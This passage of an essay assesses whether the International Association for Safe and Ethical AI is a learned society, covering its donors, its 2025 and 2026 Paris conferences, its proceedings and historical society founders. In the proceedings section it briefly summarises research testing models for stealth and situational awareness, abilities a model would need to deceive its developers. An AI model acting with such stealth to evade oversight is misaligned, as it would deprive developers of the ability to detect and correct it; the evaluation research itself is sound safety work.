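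Russell also argued in the session for measures that are not on the list. He wants strict legal liability for harm from AI, so that companies need insurance and insurers insist on safety, much as American insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories to test early electrical equipment. He also wants chips that run a program only after checking a proof that it has certain safety properties. A listener could easily mistake these for IASEAI's positions, because its president proposed them at its own event. Learned societies have this problem too, although their members can vote for a different president.

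IASEAI also plans regional chapters and is seeking accreditation with the United Nations and UNESCO. It is seeking liaison status with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) too, which would let it contribute to technical standards but not vote on them. Learned societies do all of these things, so they are weak evidence for or against IASEAI being one.

### Money

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, is IASEAI's largest known donor. It announced a grant of $1.85 million in February 2025 and one of $1.95 million in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). Both are for general support, so IASEAI can spend the money as it sees fit.

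IASEAI has had at least one other donor. Impala, a database of charities and their funders, records two grants to it in 2024, from the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research on threats to humanity's survival. (Impala gives IASEAI's headquarters as San Diego, although other descriptions put it in Paris.) The larger grant was $1.5 million and the median, which for two grants is their average, was $875,000, so the smaller must have been $250,000. It is not clear which donor gave which amount, or whether the institute's 2024 payment was part of the $1.85 million that it published a few weeks into 2025. Depending on the answers, the institute accounts for between 72 and 95 per cent of all the grants on record.

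Besides grants, IASEAI may receive dues, conference fees and gifts from individuals, but there are no public figures for these comparable to those in AAAI's tax filings. Stellar Moments reports that IASEAI takes no corporate gifts and "runs entirely on volunteers." The claim about volunteers is hard to reconcile with nearly $4 million in general support, unless most of the money goes on conferences. It may mean only that the Council and its committees are unpaid. A tax return would show what IASEAI spends on staff, but Impala does not have one for it yet.

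Seventeen months passed between the institute's two notices. If the first grant had to last until the second, it was worth about $1.3 million a year. To replace it with dues, IASEAI would have to charge each of 2,000 members about $650 a year, nearly five times what AAAI charges. IASEAI therefore probably could not survive in its present form if the institute withdrew, and everyone involved must know this. Even without instructions from the institute, IASEAI's leaders might hesitate to publicise a finding that embarrassed the institute, or to hire someone who had attacked it.

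This matters more because the institute takes sides in politics. In March 2026 it joined trade unions, religious groups and the campaign group Pause AI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. A company that disliked one of IASEAI's findings could point to the institute's funders and dismiss the finding as campaigning. That would often be unfair, but a body that wants to speak for researchers has to worry about it.

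In IASEAI's defence, new associations need money before they have many members, and general support leaves a recipient much freer than a grant for a particular project. AI companies have far more at stake in regulation than any charity does, so independence from them probably matters most for IASEAI's policy work. The grants also seem unlikely to have shaped Russell's views. In March 2023, well over a year before IASEAI existed, he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute most likely gave the money because it already agreed with him.

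The last point is a good defence of Russell but a weaker one of the association. Some IASEAI members do not share his views or the institute's, and if members have no vote, the president and the main donor could agree on a course that most of them would reject. Elections would be a better safeguard against this than a second large donor, especially if both donors came from the same circle.

### How IASEAI does on the six tests

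IASEAI meets the first half of the membership test because individuals can join. Its affiliates do not disqualify it, since many of the societies that Late and colleagues surveyed also had both kinds of member. It only partly meets the second half, which requires people to join because of what they study. Many members are researchers, but others are campaigners, humanitarian workers or policy staff who join because they want AI to be safe and fair. Members have that cause in common, rather than the interest in a field of research that AAAI's members share.

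IASEAI has not been shown to meet the election criterion. A clear provision in its bylaws or a first contested vote would be enough to show that it does.

The verdict depends mainly on the purpose test, which IASEAI fails on balance. Its mission statement doesn't settle this, because AAAI's has a similar aim. But AAAI still mainly serves research, whereas IASEAI aims to bring about a certain state of the world, and research is one of its four ways of doing so. Its goals for research are also much less specific than its goals for policy. The best evidence on the other side is its conference, which may well take up more of its time and money than anything else, and a reader who gives the conference more weight could reasonably disagree.

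IASEAI does better on the test of having a meeting or journal. It holds a conference every year, and Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, a series on AAAI's website, had 58 items by the summer of 2026. AAAI Press prepares the papers for publication and IASEAI takes the copyright, so the young association relies on an established society to publish its work. Alignment and ethics both still rely on the big machine learning conferences, however, so IASEAI's conference is not the main one for either field.

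IASEAI counts awards among its activities but does not seem to have a fellowship like AAAI's, so it only partly passes the test on honours. It appears to fail the test on income, because its only known money comes from grants. A learned society does not have to charge dues. IAAIL's *Stay Informed, Stay Connected* explains that membership of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, which connects researchers through its conferences and journal, is free. IASEAI would fail the income test because it relies on donors, even if it turned out to charge a fee.

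IASEAI is best described as an advocacy association with a scholarly conference. It has some features of a coalition, but a pure coalition would not have 2,000 individual members. It is unclear whether members can vote, but the description holds either way, because a body whose members elect every officer can still exist mainly to change policy, as many environmental groups do. If members can vote, they could turn IASEAI into a learned society by electing people who put research first. Alignment researchers would then have to share it with ethicists, lawyers and campaigners, who may prefer it as it is.

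## The IASEAI conferences of 2025 and 2026

IASEAI has held two conferences, both in Paris in February. The first was largely a platform for famous speakers in the week before a summit of world leaders. The second was bigger and led to a volume of papers, from which readers can see what kind of research the association attracts.

### The first conference

IASEAI met on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on economic policy. The AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, opened in Paris three days later. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed the conference first among the week's highlights, and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, spoke at it. Attendance was free but by invitation. According to civictech.guide's directory entry, *Conference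 of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster to be considered. Everyone else could watch the livestream.

The programme had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, whose associates were among the speakers. Alignment was one of at least six tracks. The others included global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, interpretability and the control of real systems.

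ICT4Peace lists ten main speakers. Five are best known for their work on safety or their warnings about it: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford come from AI ethics. The other three were the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. Ressa's subject is the damage that online platforms do to public debate, so one could count her under ethics, but safety would still have the most speakers.

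One of the more technical talks was Evi Micha's, on a flaw in how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward function, a formula that gives every possible answer a score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model assumes that a person will prefer A with probability

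e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73 per cent chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This effectively assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality and that disagreements are noise.

Micha treated the problem as an election instead. Each person has her own ranking of the answers, and the reward function is the outcome of the vote. One of the most basic principles in social choice theory, the study of voting rules, is that if everybody prefers A to B, the outcome should rank A above B. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model can violate even this principle. In Micha's setting, a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so changing one weight changes the scores of many answers at once, and the weights that best fit all the comparisons together may get a unanimous one wrong. The failure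 is avoidable if each person's own ranking also comes from such a sum, because copying one person's weights would then preserve every unanimous preference. Micha called this problem "linear social choice" and proposed new rules for it. Her result shows that the failure is possible, but it is less clear how often it happens when a company trains a real chatbot.

The talk's subject belongs to both of IASEAI's communities. The method is mathematical, but ethicists have asked for years whose preferences should count in alignment, and how much. Giada Pistilli approached this question differently in a poster on CIVICS, a dataset for examining the cultural values in language models. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's long report, describes how Pistilli's team gathered the prompts through personal contacts instead of scraping them from the web, to keep their cultural context. She wanted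 to know whose values should guide alignment when even ideas of human rights vary between cultures. Micha's rules would not answer that, because somebody has to choose the voters before the rules can be applied.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, spoke on a panel about who decides when AI is safe enough. She conceded that nobody yet knows which limits and standards to impose, but argued that governments should now build the capacity to act, so that they can respond quickly when the evidence improves. She also wanted regulation to be built into existing legal and economic systems rather than superficially added to them. People who disagree about the risks can still support her proposal. It would probably be harder to get through a parliament, because legislators will want to know what a new regulator would do before they fund it.

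Some speakers from the two communities reached similar conclusions. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist who attended, summarises Tegmark's case against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Tegmark argued that "tool AI", built for limited purposes, can provide the benefits people want, such as better medicine, and that nobody knows how to control AGI. He wanted regulators to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs, and pointed out that drug companies don't tell the regulator that next year's product is inevitable. Mitchell, the ethicist, similarly argued that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed."

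*Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, reports an "overwhelming consensus" among Hinton, Mitchell, Dragan and Bengio that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. But Dragan runs safety and alignment at a company that is trying to build AGI. She presumably thinks researchers can work out how to control it while building it, whereas Tegmark does not, so the consensus may have been weaker than it sounded.

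Stiglitz used the word "alignment" in a different sense, to mean a match between companies' interests and society's. He thought these interests diverge and considered full alignment "essentially impossible." According to Knott's summary, he held that the main problems with AI are social and political rather than technical. If he is right, a model that does exactly what its developer wants could make matters worse, because the developer's aims are the problem. An alignment researcher can accept much of this and still think that somebody has to solve the technical problem too. But it is unusual for a keynote speaker at an association's main meeting to consider the problem some of its members work on secondary.

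Ressa argued that the online information system now rewards lying, and said the "AI people" in front of her were partly responsible. Crawford warned that more efficient models may increase total energy use, because people use models more when they are cheaper. She wanted regulators to demand full accounts of companies' energy sources and emissions.

In his keynote, Hinton argued that language models understand what they process in much the way people do. He compared the dispute over this to the one over climate change before scientists agreed, and thought that without agreement people would misjudge what AI can do. He also pointed out that AI systems can share what they learn by synchronising trillions of bits, whereas people must pass on knowledge in small pieces. A scientific body could help settle whether language models understand, or at least establish how many researchers hold each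 view, but there is no sign that IASEAI tried to do this in Paris.

The posters were at least as varied. According to SCTY, they ranged from Islamic ethics and AI caregivers to a tool that detects manipulative habits in chatbots, such as flattery and tricks to keep users talking. The attendee also spoke to Rishab Jain about supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In his team's experiments, combining human and AI oversight improved judgement but risked making people rely too much on the AI.

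### The call to action

IASEAI ended its first conference with a ten-point call to action. Accounts of it mention five demands, only one of which is about research:

| Demand | Kind |
|---|---|
| More publicly funded research | Research |
| Binding safety standards | Policy |
| Global cooperation | Policy |
| Preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society | Policy |
| Recognising how significant new developments in AI are | Neither, or a premise for both |

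The statement's other points could change the balance, and people who wrote about it in the week of a political summit may have focused on its political parts. Even the demand about research is addressed to governments, which would have to fund it. Unlike the *Singapore Consensus*, it does not set out problems for researchers to work on.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes the statement as derived from the research and deliberations at the conference. This can be only partly true, because the statement came out on the second day of a two-day conference. The organisers must have written most of it beforehand or written it very fast, so it is more like the position of IASEAI's leaders than the findings of a meeting.

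It had little visible effect on the summit. Fifty-eight countries signed a declaration that, as Knott notes, contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The United States and Britain did not sign it. Diplomats had probably agreed most of the text before IASEAI met, so the outcome is a weak test of the association's influence, but it does show how far the mood among governments had changed since Russell and his colleagues began planning IASEAI.

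### What attendees thought of it

The most important criticism of IASEAI came from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group that shares many of its aims. In *IASEAI '25* (2025), a CAIP representative wrote that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety." CAIP wanted the debate to include people who are sceptical of regulation because of economic competition, national security or a general dislike of government oversight.

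The invitation policy probably contributed to this, since people who have to explain their interest in safe and ethical AI will mostly favour it. Knott noticed more sceptics at another event in Paris that week, the AI, Science and Society conference, where Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, called AI regulation "medieval."

How much the criticism matters depends on what the conference was for. A research meeting on AI safety can reasonably consist of people who think the subject is important. But a call to action is meant to persuade lawmakers, who will discount it if all the attendees already agreed. LeCun is also a leading AI researcher, and his disagreement with Bengio and Hinton is partly about how AI systems work and what they are likely to become, so a society that represented the field would want that argument at its meeting.

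Forrester, which makes its money by advising businesses that buy AI, complained that such businesses were "conspicuously absent", although they could demand safer products. The companies that sell AI had sent people. Forrester also reported that participants disagreed about fairness. Some thought that nobody could remove bias from AI systems, while Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon University proposed combining several measures of fairness in an order of priority, following the philosopher John Rawls.

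Attendees also differed on the conference's main focus. Forrester wrote of an "existential urgency" throughout. By contrast, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, praised the safety discussions at the side events, including IASEAI's, for engaging seriously with present-day harms instead of hypothetical risks in the institute's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). Both could be right about the sessions they remembered, since there were more than 40 talks and several tracks, and people from either community could spend most of the two days on their own subject.

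### The second conference

IASEAI held its second conference from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, and called the conference the most important meeting on AI governance of the year. "Researchers" is probably a loose description, since many of IASEAI's members and affiliates do other work. Even so, 800 people is a lot for the second meeting of a fifteen-month-old association.

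Descriptions of the meeting mostly concern policy. Forbes presented it as a warning to company boards. *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, from the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre, describes the meeting's focus as global governance and safety standards, with an emphasis on the need for international "red lines". Marko Grobelnik, a researcher at the institute, spoke at the meeting about monitoring AI in real time. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reports a panel on the AI & Human Rights Index, which Nathan Walker presented. These accounts give little sign that the conference also published a long volume of research papers, several of them highly technical.

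It is unclear when and where IASEAI will meet in 2027. If it keeps to February, it may compete for speakers and audience with AAAI, which has scheduled its main conference for 16 to 23 February.

### What the proceedings contain

All the papers in AAAI's *Proceedings of IASEAI Conference* are dated 15 July 2026, a little under five months after the meeting. The volume has 58 items, ordered alphabetically by first author. The count below covers 25 of them (43 per cent), from Li to Scher. Surnames have little to do with subject, so these should be a fair sample, though a small one.

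Each paper went into one group, according to the main subject of its title:

| Group | What it includes | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and frontier safety | Behaviour, safeguards and safety testing of general-purpose models | 5 | 20% |
| Reliability of narrower systems | Dependability of robots, cars, medical tools and other systems with a particular use | 5 | 20% |
| Ethics | Bias, privacy, transparency, values, and effects on people or the environment | 8 | 32% |
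| Governance | Laws, policies, treaties, risk assessment, control of infrastructure, and public opinion on rules | 6 | 24% |
| None of these | Research on the safety and ethics fields themselves | 1 | 4% |

The paper outside the four main groups is Roytburg and Miller's, on the divide between safety and ethics research.

In the first group, the paper closest to alignment is by Mary Phuong and colleagues, who tested advanced models for stealth, the ability to act without a supervisor noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to recognise one's own circumstances, such as being tested. A model would need something like both to deceive its developers reliably. Punya Pandey and colleagues studied how fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Ravi Pandya and colleagues applied control theory, the mathematics of steering machines,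 to get a model out of a dangerous course of action where an ordinary safeguard would just make it refuse.

The papers on narrower systems have little in common with these. One is about predicting foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario after they leave hospital, and another presents a simulator that tests self-driving cars in rare situations. The ethics papers include a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact, and a study of how people's wish to hand a task to a robot relates to the time the task takes and to their well-being. The governance papers include a review of 775 data centres outside the United States and a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

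Several papers could fit in a different group. A method for testing how chatbots respond to users with psychosis is in the first group because it is a safety test of general-purpose models, but it could count as ethics. So could a paper arguing that safety evaluations should take account of cascading effects. A paper in the second group, on safety filters for reinforcement learning, could belong in the first. Depending on these choices, the share for alignment and frontier safety ranges from 12 to 24 per cent. If the 25 papers are treated as a random sample, the figure of 20 per cent also has a sampling uncertainty of roughly 12 percentage points either way.

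The true share for the whole volume is therefore probably between a tenth and a third, with a best guess of about a dozen papers. Two of the governance papers, on superintelligence and on the safety policies of leading AI companies, are also about advanced AI. Including them would raise the sample's share to 28 per cent, but people can do that kind of work without doing alignment research. By comparison, the twelve venues that Roytburg and Miller searched each averaged about 40 papers a year on safety alone, though their definition of safety probably covers some papers that this count puts under reliability. An alignment researcher will find more alignment research at a large machine learning conference.

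The mix also differs from that of the main speakers in 2025, half of whom came from safety. The two figures are from different years, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that organisers choose the main speakers, while the contents of a volume depend on who submits. Alignment researchers can already submit to bigger conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where a paper does more for a career than one at a new meeting. Authors who combine law, social science and computing have fewer good places to publish, so IASEAI has more to offer them.

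### Compared with a learned society's annual meeting

The first IASEAI conference, in 2025, was free but by invitation only, which made it cheaper than a typical academic meeting but harder to get into. The obvious comparison is the conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI runs with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), because it covers half of IASEAI's subject. Its October 2026 meeting in Malmö was open to anyone who could afford the fee and the journey, with a special rate for members. IASEAI's policy helps people who have no travel budget or employer to pay for them, if they are invited. It also allows the organisers to exclude critics, whether or not IASEAI ever did so. The main reason for the policy may have been the limited seating at the OECD's conference centre. A free meeting also gives researchers less reason to join the association, because it cannot offer members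 a discount.

The second conference seems to have had a fairly conventional peer review. A paper template on Overleaf, a website for writing scientific papers, hides the authors' names in the version for submission. Authors who posted a named version online could not mention which conference they had sent it to. AAAI Press then allowed accepted papers ten pages of content plus references, and told authors to put technical appendices elsewhere. These are ordinary rules in computer science. (The sample footer for authors who use Word names AAAI as the copyright holder instead of IASEAI, which looks like a leftover from AAAI's own template.)

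Outsiders cannot judge from the rules how strict the reviewers were. To allow comparison with established meetings, IASEAI would have to publish the number of submissions and, ideally, the reviews. For its main 2027 conference, AAAI set a full-paper deadline at the end of July 2026, with a first round of rejections in September, author responses to reviewers in October, and final decisions at the end of November. AAAI needs this system to handle tens of thousands of submissions. A conference that publishes 58 papers could do without the first round, but authors would still benefit from a chance to reply.

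Many learned societies hold a general meeting at their annual conference, where officers report on the year and members can question them, propose motions and sometimes vote. The clearest difference at IASEAI's two conferences is that accounts of them describe no general meeting, election or vote on a motion. A general meeting is not essential, since members can also elect their leaders by ballot, as AAAI's do. The call to action was the closest thing to collective business. But attendees in 2025 were invited and did not have to be members, so even a unanimous show of hands would not have shown what IASEAI's membership thought of it.

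## Whether founding a society marks a new discipline

Even with IASEAI, alignment researchers have no learned society of their own, but it is not obvious how much this matters. It would matter more if founding a society marked a new discipline, because the lack of one would then suggest that alignment is not yet a discipline. Writers usually support this idea with a remark by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, but the remark covers less than it seems to. The histories of three societies that researchers have founded since Kuhn made it are a better test.

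### What Kuhn wrote

Kuhn wrote in "The Route to Normal Science", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that scientists have usually founded specialist journals and societies, and claimed a place for their subject in the curriculum, when their group first accepted a single paradigm. He used "paradigm" to mean a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that serves as a model for later research. It must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and must leave them plenty of problems to solve.

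One of his main examples is electricity. In the early eighteenth century, almost every important experimenter had a different view of it. Some thought attraction was the basic phenomenon and repulsion a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and a few of these tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of his rivals, although his theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians could then stop arguing about fundamentals and study selected problems in much more detail. The profession ignored the few who kept to the older views. It makes sense that journals and societies would follow, since authors who agree on the foundations can write short papers for one another, and a group with a fairly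 definite boundary knows whom to admit.

In the same passage, Kuhn exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need. He also limited the remark to a period that began about 150 years before he wrote and had only recently ended, when "the paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own." After that, a group might want a society for the status. A few pages earlier, he had set aside fields like biochemistry, which formed when mature specialties divided and recombined, because they do not begin with competing schools.

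Kuhn's remark therefore applies to the natural sciences between roughly 1810 and the middle of the twentieth century. Alignment falls outside that scope because it is much newer and because people work on it largely to prevent harm. Anyone who cites Kuhn to argue that alignment can't have a paradigm because it has no society goes further than he did.

Kuhn revised part of this view in a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He admitted that he had defined paradigms and scientific communities in terms of each other, and recommended identifying the community first. For large groups such as chemists, he thought people's highest degrees, the journals they read and the societies they belonged to were usually enough to identify the community. He also now held that even the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms of a sort, and that the field acquires a more useful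 kind as it matures, one that identifies puzzles and supplies clues to solving them. On this view, belonging to a society is good evidence of belonging to a scientific community, but much weaker evidence of how mature that community's science is.

A field has a disciplinary identity when people inside and outside it agree on its questions, its methods, its standards of good work and who is competent to judge that work. A paradigm is one way to reach this agreement, but not the only one. Historians can mostly recognise a competent piece of history, and universities know whom to ask about it, although history has no paradigmatic work like Newton's *Opticks*. Disciplinary identity also comes in degrees. Researchers may share questions for years before they share methods, and a government may treat them as experts before they have agreed on either.

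### Sign, result or cause

Kuhn wrote only that new societies "have usually been associated" with a first paradigm, without saying whether either causes the other. The founding of a society could be a sign that a discipline exists. It could be a result, if researchers found societies once they have become a discipline. Or it could be a cause, because running meetings and journals together helps turn a scattered group into a discipline.

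These readings overlap, since a result is often a good sign of whatever produced it, but different evidence counts against each. If a field has had a society for decades and still has no clear identity, the society was a poor sign. If researchers found a society before their field has an identity, the society can't be a result of that identity. The causal reading is the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing what would have happened without the society. It also matters most in practice for alignment. If societies help to make disciplines, alignment researchers have a reason to found one now, but if societies only follow disciplines, founding one early would achieve little.

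### Mullins's four stages

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins described in the early 1970s how a new specialty grows out of personal contacts. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises his four stages:

1. In the normal stage, a few established researchers have come to see some problem in a similar way. They may not know one another, and nobody coordinates their work.
2. In the network stage, pairs and threes of them discuss the work regularly, publish together and recruit others. If they have some early success, they may set out a programme for further research.
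3. In the cluster stage, they become conscious of being a group, and other scientists give them a name. They gather with their students at one or a few institutions.
4. In the specialty stage, the students succeed and move elsewhere, and institutions begin to train and recruit people for the specialty as a matter of routine.

Mullins thought that most groups never complete the sequence. They need a research programme, a good organiser, a place to train students, and money. His main case was the phage group, which studied viruses that infect bacteria and helped to create molecular biology. In the 1940s Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, saw that he would not get enough students soon enough in the ordinary way, so he and his colleagues started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, which became the centre of the group.

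Founding a society is not one of the four stages, but it would fit best between the third and the fourth, when the group has outgrown the few places where everybody knew each other and needs a formal way to keep in touch. A society is therefore a fairly late result of growth, and that growth does not depend on a paradigm in Kuhn's strict sense. Harvey argues persuasively that Mullins used the word "paradigm" so loosely that "research programme" would have done as well.

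Harvey's other criticisms are more damaging. The phage group was important, but scientists identified it as a group only in retrospect, and when Mullins applied his stages to American sociology, he got much of the history of the Chicago sociologists wrong. The model is easy to fit to any successful field, because people in such a field must have talked to each other and trained students. It is still useful for describing how far a field has developed. Alignment looks like a large cluster that is partly a specialty. It has a name, something like a programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and an equivalent of the summer course in MATS, but many of its jobs still depend on a few companies and donors.

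### Frickel and Gross on intellectual movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare intellectual change to politics. A movement in their sense is an organised effort, lasting for a limited time, to promote a programme of research that others in the field find objectionable. It is political because its success would redistribute attention, jobs and money. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists their four propositions, which in plainer words are:

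1. A movement is more likely to start when people of high standing are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get funding, posts, data and prestige.
3. It is also more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with possible recruits.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that appeals to the concerns of people already in the field.

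A society helps with the last three. It can lend prestige and apply for grants, its meetings bring recruits together with members, and its founders have to choose a name and a description of what the members do. The theory therefore makes the causal reading plausible, though the society is only a tool the movement uses. Frickel told Muehlhauser that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances for them, and that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science by themselves.

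He said the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing a field. He also pointed out that we can learn little from a case study about the broader conditions in which movements arise. The propositions concern only what makes a movement more or less likely to succeed, so three societies can illustrate them but could hardly refute them.

### Cryptology: a paradigm, then a society

Cryptology is the study of codes and secure communication. For most of its history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can unlock it.

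This was close to what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. It attracted a lasting group of researchers and gave them well-defined puzzles, such as finding mathematical operations that are easy to perform and very hard to reverse without the key. The researchers also agreed on what counted as a solution, so when Adi Shamir found a fast way to break one of the earliest public-key schemes in 1982, cryptologists could check that the scheme was broken.

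That year David Chaum, the organiser of the Crypto '82 conference in Santa Barbara, proposed an international association in his opening remarks. According to contemporary reports in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, so many conferences had taken place in a short time that several people thought somebody should coordinate them. Attendees nominated a committee of seven: Chaum, Diffie, Henry Beker, Ernest Brickell, Robert Jueneman, David Kahn and Stephen Kent. They met on the last day and named the new body the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Four of the seven worked for companies and one for a national laboratory, and only Chaum was listed at a university. A field can therefore found a society even if many of its leading people work in industry.

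The new association's first meeting was Eurocrypt '83, held in Udine, Italy, from 21 to 25 March 1983. The association co-sponsored it with the research centre that provided the building, but it is unclear who else paid for the early work or how many people joined at first. Cryptologists already had a journal, *Cryptologia*, of which Kahn was an editor, and the association started its own *Journal of Cryptology* only in 1988. The encyclopedia entry *International Association for Cryptologic Research* gives the association's 2013 membership as 1,702. According to IACR, its 2025 meetings included large conferences in Madrid, Santa Barbara and Melbourne.

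Cryptology's paradigm came six years before its society, which seems to support the view that a society results from a paradigm. But the founders' immediate problem was a crowded conference calendar, which researchers could have without a paradigm. The paradigm probably mattered indirectly, by attracting enough people to fill the conferences. Cryptology is also largely a technology, and Kuhn exempted such fields from his account, so the case may fit it partly by chance.

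### Risk analysis: a journal in search of an owner

Risk analysts estimate how likely a chemical, a reactor or a flood is to harm people, and advise on what to do about it. The United States passed many environmental laws in the 1970s, and agencies, companies and universities hired people trained in toxicology, engineering, geography, psychology and other subjects to do this work. Many of them felt cut off from their original disciplines. They also found it hard to publish. Journals on the causes of cancer, for instance, were strictly for papers on that subject and rarely published one on how to assess or manage the risk.

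In early 1979 Robert Cumming, a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, set out to start a journal for them. He lectured at eleven laboratories in five European countries, worked out the idea with the Stockholm geneticist Lars Ehrenberg, and then sounded out 40 to 50 American scientists (Deisler and Schwing, 2020, *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000*). He had not yet thought of founding a society.

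The idea of a society came up on 1 October 1979, when Cumming and Robert Tardiff of the National Academy of Sciences convened a steering group. Its members had to decide who would own the journal. They worried a commercial publisher would take control away from scientists, and most agreed with Gary Flamm, of the US Food and Drug Administration, that a society would be the best owner. They began drafting its constitution by marking up a copy of the Society of Toxicology's. The Society for Risk Analysis dates its incorporation to 28 August 1980.

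The first issue of *Risk Analysis* came out in March 1981 (Thompson, Deisler and Schwing, 2005, *Interdisciplinary Vision*). The society had about 300 members by then and 443 by its first annual meeting on 2 June, held during a workshop at the National Academy of Sciences. (The abstract of Deisler and Schwing's history dates the business meeting to 1 June, but the main text gives 2 June.) Regular members paid $30 a year. The Sloan Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an office of the Environmental Protection Agency supported the workshop. The society had a little over $4,000, excluding the workshop's accounts. It has held a meeting every year since 1981, but its current membership is unclear.

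The best candidate for a paradigm is a 1969 paper in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, which Deisler and Schwing call perhaps the first systematic study of risk as a modern social problem. Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept in return for a given benefit, and concluded that they tolerate far more when they take the risk voluntarily. His paper prompted a good deal of research, but it did not settle how to do risk analysis. Toxicologists went on estimating the effects of doses, while nuclear engineers calculated how likely different sequences of failures were. The steering group could not decide whether people's perceptions of risk belonged in the journal, and the workshop at the first annual meeting was about how actual and perceived risks differ.

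The identity of risk analysis was still in doubt long after its society was founded. In 1983 two of its leading researchers, Jeanne Kasperson and Robert Kates, called it "an unruly adolescent field." Deisler and Schwing's history, which runs to 2000, lists the question of whether there is a central discipline or profession of risk analysis as a continuing issue. This is good evidence against treating a society as a sign of a discipline. It also shows that a society is not enough to create one, because the doubt remained after risk analysts had had a journal, elected officers and annual meetings for two decades.

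Kuhn could reply that risk analysis serves regulators and so falls under his exemption. That would defend his remark, but the remark would then be irrelevant to alignment, which in this respect is more like risk analysis than optics.

### Neuroscience: a society for a field that its founders were still defining

People studied the nervous system long before anyone called themselves a neuroscientist. Anatomists, physiologists, biochemists, psychologists and psychiatrists worked on it in separate departments. In 1962 Francis Schmitt founded the Neurosciences Research Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to bring them together. Three years later the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to survey American brain research. The committee found a lively community that lacked focus, according to *Neuroscience Before Neuroscience, 1945-1969*, part of the Society for Neuroscience's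 official history.

The committee's members agreed in June 1967 that brain scientists needed a formal organisation. Linking the existing local clubs in a federation would have been quicker, but Robert Doty, a physiologist, doubted that a federation would reach people who worked in isolation. His survey of scientists also showed strong support for something better than the existing bodies. On 16 June 1969, the 20 people meeting at the National Academy of Sciences became the founding members of a single society. Besides Doty, the leading figures included the physiologist Ralph Gerard, who had headed the committee, the psychologist Neal Miller, the administrator Louise Marshall, and Edward Perl, who had drafted the constitution and became acting president.

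According to historians of the Society for Neuroscience, its founders argued about the name. One concern was that "brain" might put off people who studied the spinal cord or single molecules. Gerard and Marshall insisted on the singular "neuroscience" because it denoted one unified field, while the plural would have suggested a merger of old ones. The unity they hoped for mostly did not exist yet.

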